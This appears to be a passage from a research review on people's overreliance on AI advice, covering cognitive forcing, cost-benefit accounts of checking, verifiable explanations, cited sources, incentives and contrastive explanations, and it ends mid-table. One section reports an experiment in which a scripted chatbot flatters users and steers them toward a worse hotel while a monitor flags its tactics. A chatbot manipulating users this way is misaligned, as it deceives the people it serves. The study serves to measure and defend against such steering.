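Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos conclude that forcing mainly helped people who like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is thin. Forcing significantly reduced wrong acceptance among high scorers but not among low scorers, but a difference in significance does not show that the effects differ. Both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). Only the results for the complete decision point to a clear advantage for high scorers. Low scorers' lower wrong-acceptance rate does not indicate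 better judgement, because they more often chose some other wrong ingredient.

People who scored high on enjoyment of thinking trusted the forcing designs less than the explanation designs and were less keen to use them, while low scorers' ratings barely changed. If that pattern holds, designers could use stricter steps with the people least inclined to think unprompted, without putting them off.

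### When the task is more than a choice

In the nutrition task, giving a first answer meant selecting from two lists. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes a test of the answer-first design in a longer task. Participants read a conversation and used a document to write a correct reply. Some had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's, which sometimes contained hallucinations (statements the AI had made up).

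Requiring people to write their own reply before seeing the AI's did reduce reliance, since those who saw the AI's reply straight away used more of it in their final text. However, the requirement did not offset the damage that hallucinations did to the quality of the replies. Writing first gives people a reply to compare with the AI's, but it doesn't make it easier to check whether an unfamiliar statement is true, because they still have to go back to the document.

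Answering first did not fully protect the medical students in the study by Khanna and colleagues either. When their first answer was right, explanations of wrong advice still weakened their belief in the correct medicine.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues published a test of partial explanations in 2025. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on its incorrect answers than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution relied on them least. If forcing works by making people fill gaps, the partial explanation should have protected them better than the complete one.

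This result doesn't fit well with the theory behind forcing. Partial explanations did reduce overreliance relative to the baseline, which alone would seem to support forcing, but full explanations reduced it further even though they left nothing to work out. The simplest interpretation is that the content of the solution helped people find errors, and leaving part of it out made this harder.

It also seems to conflict with the finding that explanations make people accept more wrong answers. The difference may be that a reader who follows a complete solution to a problem can find a faulty step, whereas the explanation of the heart trace contained no false statement to find. When the full reasoning makes an answer easy to check, withholding part of it to provoke thought makes checking harder.

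### Biased advice about psychiatric patients

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a 2023 paper on AI support in depression care, noted some evidence that cognitive forcing helps physicians, but said nobody had explored its effect on psychiatric decisions. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues have since tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 373 participants, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. Participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies after receiving biased AI recommendations. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, all three designs failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

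The type of error may explain the contrast with the nutrition task. A missing ingredient is visible in a single photograph, whereas bias is a pattern across many patients, such as a tendency to rate one group as more dangerous than another with the same symptoms. Each recommendation may look reasonable by itself, so pausing over one case would not reveal the bias. The AI's bias may also match a prejudice the person already holds, in which case they would make the same mistake when answering first without the AI.

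The result for need for cognition fits the nutrition experiment's warning better than that experiment's own data did. But when a design fails overall, a clearer failure in one group doesn't show that it worked in the other.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now present a plan before or alongside their work, listing the steps they will take to write a report or summarise a meeting. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review such plans, together with the drafts based on them. The five writing tasks included an analysis of product reviews and a rewrite of council minutes. In three of the tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing or inappropriate step, and the draft repeated the error.

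Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. One group then went straight to giving feedback. A second group selected a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A third picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth answered both kinds of question. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mention of the planted error.

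Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. However, the only significant difference was between this question and the what-if question (p = 0.008), which had the highest overreliance. Neither differed significantly from having no forcing step. The study therefore shows at most that one forcing question was better than another. Even that is less certain than the p-value suggests, because the test appears to treat each person's judgements on the three flawed tasks as if they came from different people. Underreliance on the error-free plans did not differ significantly between the groups.

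A second analysis, which did account for repeated judgements by the same person, gave the opposite result. People who considered assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who had no forcing step (an odds ratio of 0.45, p = 0.002). This analysis also reverses the raw ranking of the four groups, and it shows higher accuracy on plans with errors, where the raw data show lower accuracy. As published, the two analyses can't both be right. One possible cause is that the second analysis counted inaccurate feedback as the outcome. In that case, the question about assumptions would have roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, and the evidence for it would be stronger than the paper claims.

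The two questions asked for different kinds of thinking, but they also gave people different amounts of information. The assumptions question had multiple-choice options, written by GPT-4o, that spelled out what each step of the plan might take for granted, along with one distractor. The what-if question came from a fixed template and added no information about the plan. If the assumptions question really is better, the extra information could be the reason.

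Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though the people who answered it missed the most errors. How hard they felt they had thought was a poor indicator of whether they had found any errors.

### Writing down a reason

The strongest result for forcing comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), an experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a proposal for a data analysis, then each received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and four were deliberately flawed. Among the flawed suggestions, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the last proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

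The main comparison involved 129 students. Half clicked to accept or reject each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Clicks only | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 points without visibly reducing correct acceptance. Discrimination, calculated from these rates, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, a much larger improvement than in the nutrition experiment. Acceptance fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, so the result does not depend on one obvious mistake.

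If people accept sound suggestions as often as before, the intervention improves decisions however accurate the AI is. But the confidence interval for sound suggestions includes a drop of four or five points, and with a five-point drop the intervention would do more harm than good if the AI were right more than 83% of the time (24/(24 + 5)). GPT-4.1 gave bad advice half the time only because the researchers had told it to. A current system would do so far less often, so a loss on sound suggestions too small for this experiment to detect could outweigh the gain.

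A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions at once, as many commercial writing tools allow. About 32% did, nearly the same share as among students who had to click on each suggestion separately, so extra clicks alone evidently didn't reduce wholesale acceptance. Tao and colleagues conclude that having to give a reason made the difference, but they could not rule out the effect of spending more time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without. Being asked for a reason may also hint that some suggestions are bad, though such a hint would probably have lowered acceptance of sound suggestions too.

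The students' reasons were often poor. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, their most common justification was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others applied a general principle, such as that more evidence is always good, without looking at the case, or repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. Some students also made correct rejections for bad reasons. Only 14 of the 64 students rejected the invented theory because they doubted it was true. Many others rejected it because it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, and some of these seemed to believe that a proposal should avoid counterarguments. These students would presumably have rejected a real theory for the same reasons.

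### Forced replies in a long conversation

Nearly all the evidence on forcing comes from separate decisions, but people often receive AI advice during a conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in this setting with 150 people. Each person planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot over 15 turns, then researched a presentation over another 13. At ten points in the two conversations, the chatbot tried to steer the user, for example by flattering them or warmly recommending a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. The user made a choice after each attempt, and the researchers counted how often people went along with the chatbot.

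A separate program monitored the conversation and, in two of the groups, interrupted when it detected an attempt. It showed a warning with the name of the suspected tactic and a request to reconsider. One group could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

People who received no warnings went along with 71.7% of the steering attempts. The dismissable warning reduced this significantly, to 53.7% (p = 0.004). The researchers had predicted that the forced reply would work best, but people in that group went along with 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. With 30 people per group, the experiment detected no benefit from forcing a reply, but it doesn't show that forcing did harm.

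Two other groups learned about the manipulative tactics before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Their compliance rates were almost identical (60.0% without the exercise and 59.3% with it), so the exercise made no measurable difference. The paper reports compliance only for choices that followed a steering attempt, so its results don't show whether the people who resisted had become better at judging the chatbot's suggestions or were rejecting more of them in general.

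Writing may have helped the students and not the chatbot users because the students gave reasons for decisions about a text that they had just written and knew well. The chatbot users were often interrupted during another task to answer a question. Judging by the program's error rates, it interrupted each of them about 13 times in 28 turns, and nearly four of those interruptions came at points where the script contained no attempt to steer. Users could type anything to continue. Under these conditions, replying can become just another step before the next message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that the effort of replying may also have distracted people from the chatbot's message, or that people used the reply to justify a choice they already favoured, but they did not test either explanation.

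### Missing knowledge and habit

More time helps people only if they have a way to tell that the answer is wrong. In the nutrition task they could look at the photograph, and without the AI they found the right ingredient for about half of the meals that the AI got wrong. The students could compare each suggestion with their own proposal. They had the most trouble with the invented theory, because they couldn't use their proposal to check whether the theory existed. The students who doubted it had tried to look it up, knew something about theories of learning, or suspected that it needed checking.

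Tao and colleagues infer that forcing may mostly help people who are already well prepared, though they could not test this because they had not measured what students knew beforehand. This concern is separate from the one about need for cognition, since even a motivated novice may think hard about a wrong diagnosis and end up more convinced of it because every textbook statement in the explanation checks out. By contrast, the doctors who used the original medical checklists had the relevant training and mainly needed to apply it.

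Forcing also depends on people taking the step seriously, and they may stop doing so. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. The students who gave reasons and still accepted all eight suggestions spent about two minutes on them, less than half as long as the others in their group. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people assign to language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing made people defer to automated advice even more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Doctors who dismiss dozens of irrelevant warnings a day learn to dismiss new ones without reading them.

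The experiments on forcing probably underestimate this problem. The nutrition study took about 15 minutes, and the chatbot conversations were part of a 30 to 40 minute session. The forcing step was new to participants, and they used it for at most a few dozen decisions. Someone who uses an AI at work would face it thousands of times, mostly when the AI was right, and would learn that nothing bad happens when they type a few words and move on. Computer security research has found that people get used to repeated warnings, and that changing a warning's appearance slows this but doesn't prevent it.

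A 30-second wait per answer would also take up 20 minutes a day for a person who consults an AI 40 times daily. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 19 of those minutes would be spent on answers that were correct anyway. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos therefore propose using forcing only for the small share of decisions where it is likely to change the outcome.

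## Making answers cheaper to check

Cognitive forcing makes it more laborious to accept an AI's answer. Another approach is to reduce the time and effort a person needs to check whether the answer is correct. It is based on the idea that people who accept wrong answers are often making a reasonable choice about where to put their effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues presented this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and tested it in five experiments with 731 people. They point out that people override automated suggestions when a mistake would matter. For example, few people use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

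### Accept, check or solve

A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or ignore it and solve the problem alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of a right answer, mostly without being aware of it. They state this in words, but a simple version in symbols makes the predictions easier to see. Let *B* be the value of a right answer to the person, *a* the probability that the AI is right, *d* the effort of solving the problem alone, and *k* the effort of checking the AI's explanation. If solving and checking always lead to the right answer, the options are worth

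$$U_{\text{accept}} = aB, \qquad U_{\text{solve}} = B - d, \qquad U_{\text{check}} = B - k - (1-a)\,d$$

The last term is there because a person who finds an error still has to solve the problem. Checking is better than solving if *k* < *ad*, and better than accepting if *k* < (1 − *a*)(*B* − *d*).

Suppose the problem is a maze, a right answer earns 50 cents, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The effort figures below are invented, and all amounts are in cents.

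| | Effort to solve | Effort to check | Value of accepting | Value of solving | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, AI's path drawn on it | 2 | 2 | 40 | 48 | 47.6 |
| Hard maze, AI's path drawn on it | 20 | 3 | 40 | 30 | 43 |
| Hard maze, AI's path in words | 20 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 31 |

On the easy maze, the explanation makes little difference because the person can solve the maze just as quickly without it. On the hard maze, checking the answer is the best option when the path is drawn. But a path described in words takes so long to follow that the person does better by accepting the answer unchecked.

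The model also predicts that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time, accepting its answer on the hard maze would be worth 47.5 cents, while checking the drawn path would be worth only 46 cents. The person would then accept every wrong answer, although there would be fewer of them. Accepting answers unchecked may be sensible for the person but bad for others. For example, a patient usually has more to lose from a wrong diagnosis than the doctor who accepts it. Someone who overestimates the AI's accuracy will check too little even by their own standards.

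In the model, cognitive forcing adds a cost to accepting, which pushes people towards checking or solving but makes neither of them easier.

### The maze experiments

In the experiments, each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which one led out. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path to its chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error. Participants first practised with feedback and then worked without it.

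The first experiment compared the bare answer with a highlighted path, using 340 people and mazes of 10 by 10 (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) and 50 by 50 squares (hard). With the bare answer, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong answers with it on hard ones. The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes too. The paper reports model estimates instead of percentages. If these are log-odds, as seems likely from their size, the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer on a hard maze by a factor of nearly six (an estimate of 1.74, with a 95% credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76).

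The results don't include how often people accepted the AI's correct answers, but overall accuracy on hard mazes rose when people saw the path. Since the AI was right on 80% of these mazes, people can't have rejected many more of its correct answers than they did without the path.

In the second experiment, 170 new participants saw the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, on both medium and hard mazes. They accepted about as many as people who saw no explanation, which is some evidence against the idea that people accept an answer just because it comes with a reason. However, a list of turns is very different from persuasive prose.

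The third experiment made errors on hard mazes more obvious. For 16 people the path stopped when it reached a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue after crossing one. The people who saw the blue path accepted no wrong answers. This suggests that people rarely go along with an answer they know to be wrong, but the design has no practical use. To colour the path, an interface must detect that the AI has crossed a wall, and it could then reject the answer itself.

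In the fourth experiment, 114 people each received 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher and, again, when the path was highlighted.

The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued an explanation. They chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the answer for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer credits. The second offer changed after each choice to find the amount at which the person found both options equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The printed rule for adjusting the offer is slightly wrong, because it would raise the offer for someone who had just chosen the explanation twice in a row. But this error would probably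 shrink the differences between conditions, so it is unlikely to have produced them.

These results fit the cost-benefit account well, partly because the researchers had looked for a task that suited it. They had earlier preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in either one paragraph or five, but stopped them early because the effect didn't seem large. They attribute this to the harder version still being too easy, and many participants did report skimming the text for key words. That may be true, but researchers can explain any failure this way if they judge a task's difficulty only after seeing the result. The maze task was also unusual because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw.

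### Which explanations allow checking

An explanation can be quick to read and still leave people unable to check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. It compares the maze task to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long time, but checking one only requires looking at each link. A highlighted path through a maze is also quick to check, but if it crosses a wall, that only shows the path is wrong, because another path to the same exit might exist.

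Most explanations that researchers have tested don't give readers what they need to check the AI's answer. For example, an AI might say that a film review is positive and highlight the phrases that influenced it. Those phrases may be full of praise even if the review ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting lets readers check the answer when the highlighted text settles the question, such as a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia stating where Albert Einstein was born.

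An explanation that can't confirm an answer may still expose a mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps in practice. An AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons, as with the heart trace, and then the explanation doesn't expose them. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the explanation may lead a person to reject a correct answer.

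On this view, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The full list of weights in a large linear model faithfully describes its reasoning, but nobody could use it to check a prediction. A justification that the AI made up afterwards may be unfaithful and still let the reader confirm the answer. Faithfulness could matter more over time, because it helps people learn where a system tends to fail.

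Checking also requires knowledge. Fok and Weld draw on research about group problem-solving, where a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise that it is right. An explanation that a cardiologist could check in seconds may therefore be useless to a patient.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either did alone. This did not happen in 21 of the other 24. It seemed to happen in the remaining three, but people did as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, which makes it easy to call an explanation verifiable because it worked.

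Fok and Weld also make a prediction that nobody had tested. Suppose an AI is asked which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route from the start. They expect that showing only the route to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because the reader can't tell whether the other routes are longer. Showing the shortest route to each exit would let the reader compare the routes. The same problem arises in diagnosis, where evidence for one disease may fit another equally well.

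Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is expected to do better than the person, rather than judging it by whether the answer turned out to be right. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the AI's answer is the best choice even on the rare occasion when that answer is wrong. This is a fair defence of people who accept wrong answers, but the wrong-acceptance rate can still be useful for comparing designs, because an explanation that is easy to check gives people a better option than accepting blindly.

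### Written reasoning in puzzles and arguments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that written explanations helped with questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, but not with visual puzzles.

The visual puzzles show a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and people choose the panel that completes the pattern. In the first experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while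 their accuracy stayed about the same at 48.8%.

A second experiment compared formats for presenting AI answers, with 100 students in five groups of 20. Each student solved ten hard puzzles, and the AI's answer was right for six of them. Students without AI scored 24.6%, while the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. No format made students significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone. Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, which was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% when students saw the AI's probability for each option. Students agreed with the AI's correct answers 84.2% of the time with written explanations and 75.8% with probabilities.

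The seemingly large gap in recovery comes from small counts, 13 recoveries out of 80 in one group and 30 out of 80 in the other. Differences in recovery between the four AI formats just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The comparison also changes several things at once. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, whereas the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each format. The students who saw probabilities may have had errors that were easier to correct.

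The LSAT experiment had 80 students in four groups of 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied the answers, again with six right and four wrong.

| | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

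Students who read GPT-5's explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Greater suspicion can't explain this, because it would have lowered agreement with correct answers. Their accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other group, and they were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. The evidence that they were better at correcting wrong answers is less certain, because the paper reports the same test result for this measure as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

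One possible reason for the success is that the researchers had asked GPT-5 for a short comment on every answer option, much like the map with routes to all three exits. When GPT-5 chose the wrong option, students could still compare its comment on the right one with the question. Cohen and colleagues put more weight on the explanation being in the same form as the task. LSAT questions are in words, like the explanations, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes, which makes the explanation harder to check.

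The experiments can't distinguish between these reasons, because the tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities. In the revised version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues conclude only that the best kind of help depends on the task, and describe the work as an early foundation. They did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed, so the lack of significant differences on the puzzles is weak evidence that the formats work equally well.

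Another way to make written reasoning easier to check is to divide it into steps. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had the model Llama 3.3 solve mathematical word problems in steps. Each step stated a goal, premises and a partial result, and contained everything a reader needed to check it. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, and could correct a faulty step without discarding the rest.

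In an experiment with 80 people, half of the solutions were wrong. People who saw the new format rated it easier to use than ordinary reasoning (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they were no better at judging the solutions, classifying 62% correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw ordinary reasoning. People who had spotted at least one error got the AI to correct an average of 36% of the wrong solutions with the new format and 60% with ordinary reasoning. Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant, and the second comparison involved only 37 people.

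The new format may only have felt easier to check. Its solutions were about three times as long, because every step repeated information that ordinary reasoning leaves implicit. The problems were also short enough for many people to solve unaided. According to the cost-benefit model, an explanation can't help much when solving the problem takes no more effort than checking the solution.

### Quotations and sources

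For factual questions, people need evidence from outside the AI's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how much of an AI's work people should see when they check facts. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, written out its reasoning, and given a verdict and a confidence score. Each group of about 72 workers saw different parts of this material. The researchers analysed the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, because their system would leave the others to the AI. The assistant was right on 60.5% of those 280 sentences.

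Only one format helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong: the search results with the selected quotations, and no reasoning or verdict. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people in this group judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% and people without help scored 61.5%, which could be chance. (The paper also gives an overall score of 69.3% without help, about two points higher than these figures imply, so the true benefit may be smaller.)

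People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored highest, at 86%, when the assistant was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even if they also saw the confidence score. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also led to overreliance. With the verdict alone, the drop on the assistant's errors was not statistically significant.

Search results without quotations made no detectable difference, which suggests that the quotations helped by saving people the work of finding the relevant passage. Leaving out the verdict probably mattered too, because people had to reach their own instead of accepting one, which is a mild kind of cognitive forcing.

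In a later round, the pool of workers had more practice, and their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the full display with verdict and confidence now reduced it. The cost-benefit account may explain this change. Experienced workers could find good evidence themselves, so the assistant saved them less effort, but its verdict could still mislead them. These results might not apply to more typical sentences, where the assistant was right much more often and its verdict would have been more useful.

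Chatbots usually give links with their answers instead of selected quotations. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people in the United States eight two-choice questions each. Everyone saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The links worked, and the linked pages tended to be accurate.

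| | Correct-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong and Theta's mistakes often matched what people already thought. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Adding sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6 points, which was not statistically significant by itself, and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

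Sources alone prevented the most overreliance, but with an accurate AI, adding an explanation would produce more right answers. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.5 points and acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7. Under the break-even rule, the explanation therefore improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one, the AI would have to be right more often than that for the explanation to be worth adding.

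Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of this difference in accuracy may reflect the kind of person who clicks. Clicking also roughly doubled the time people spent on a question, since they still had to find the relevant fact on the page, and 63% of those who clicked on a source for a wrong answer still accepted it.

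Sources may have helped even participants who didn't open them. When Theta was wrong, these participants were right slightly more often than those who had no links (24.2% against 19.5%), though the difference could be due to chance or to differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't. Several participants also said they found an answer more credible when it had sources, even if they hadn't opened them, so fake or irrelevant links might increase overreliance.

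Readers could check some explanations without looking anything up, because the text contradicted itself. One of Theta's explanations, for example, put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

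### Paying people to be right

The cost-benefit account also predicts that people will check more when they gain more from a right answer. In the fourth maze experiment, people did accept fewer wrong answers at 50 cents per maze than at 1 cent. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of money when people had little chance of checking. Its five experiments, with 3,132 people, studied AI advice in general and did not compare explanations.

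Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that are rarely described online, so the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the first two experiments, which offered no reward for accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of questions, compared with only 6% and 3% when people could ask the AI.

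The other three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for saying "I don't know". With these payments, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The results for people with access to AI were as follows.

| | "I don't know", no money | "I don't know", with money | Correct, no money | Correct, with money |
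|---|---|---|---|---|
| People told about the money once | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| People reminded before every question | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Reminders, and advice shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Having money at stake raised accuracy by five to seven points in each experiment. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked less often. Among people who received reminders, for instance, those with money at stake asked the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. But they still did worse than people without AI, who were correct about 30% of the time in those two experiments. Even with both reminders and money at stake, people who could ask the AI rarely admitted that they didn't know, whereas people without AI did so on 41% of questions under the same conditions.

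Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no evidence of this. When people were reminded of the money, it made them slightly more willing to admit ignorance, by a similar amount with and without AI.

The cost-benefit model may explain why money had a limited effect. A higher reward gives people a reason to check only if they think the AI might be wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with access to AI rated theirs at about 75 on average, compared with 30 to 38 for people without it. Someone that confident sees little to gain from checking. Even people who doubted the AI had no explanation or source to check, so their main alternatives were to rely on memory or decline to answer.

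Since nearly all the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether money would also have made people reject correct advice. A larger reward could help people tell correct advice from wrong advice if it prompts them to check, but it could also just make them rely on their own judgement more often. That would lower their accuracy if the AI is usually right.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that there is still little research on how pay affects people's use of AI. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, have registered a trial in which people count objects in images, with AI recommendations for part of the task. The reward for a right answer is the same for everyone, but the penalty for a wrong one differs between three groups. Penalties may be closer to the incentives in many jobs, where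 people earn nothing extra for each correct decision but may be held responsible for a serious mistake.

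## Contrastive and two-sided explanations

An argument for an answer can look conclusive until the reader sees the evidence for another answer. The doctor with the misleading heart trace needed to hear about pericarditis, and an explanation could have mentioned it in two ways. A contrastive explanation gives reasons to prefer the AI's answer to a particular alternative, ideally the one the user has in mind. A two-sided explanation also gives reasons to reject the AI's answer. Some papers call both kinds "contrastive", which makes their results easy to confuse.

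### One question, three explanations

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose exercises for fictional characters. One of them, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates. The first two explanations below condense ones from the experiment, and the third is an invented two-sided version.

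| Explanation | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| One-sided | Pilates is gentle enough for Natalie, builds muscle and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group. |
| Contrastive | Many people would choose resistance training. It may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, which Natalie also wants. |
| Two-sided | For pilates: it suits Natalie's fitness and improves her flexibility. Against: resistance training may build more muscle, and muscle is one of her two goals. |

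The contrastive version includes a weakness of pilates only to outweigh it with a strength. It is also shorter because it leaves out what the two exercises have in common. The two-sided version leaves the user to decide how much the weakness matters.

### Predicting the user's alternative

A system can find out which alternative the user has in mind by asking for a first answer, but that is cognitive forcing, and people tend to dislike getting advice after they have decided. Buçinca and colleagues predicted the alternative instead. They collected choices from crowdworkers who had no AI help, and rankings from an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. From each set they fitted a scoring rule:

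$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the character, *y* is an exercise, and *g<sub>j</sub>* measures how well they match on criterion *j*, such as intensity or flexibility. The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the importance of that criterion and can differ between the crowd and the expert. The predicted alternative is the exercise that scores highest with the crowd's weights, excluding the one the AI recommends.

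The system then compares the two exercises on each criterion, using the expert's weights:

$$\Delta_j = w_j^{\text{expert}}\,\bigl[g_j(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - g_j(x, y_{\text{user}})\bigr]$$

A positive result is a point for the AI's choice, and a negative one is a point for the user's likely choice. A criterion is dropped if the exercises tie on it. GPT-4 turned the remaining points into prose and added background facts, for example that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

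In the experiment, 628 people chose among seven exercises for each of 14 characters. A simulated AI gave correct answers for ten of the characters. Everyone also answered five questions without AI before this stage and five after it.

| | Right answers during the AI stage | AI's wrong suggestions accepted | Right answers afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 31% | – | 32% |
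| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive, predicted alternative | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, after the person's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

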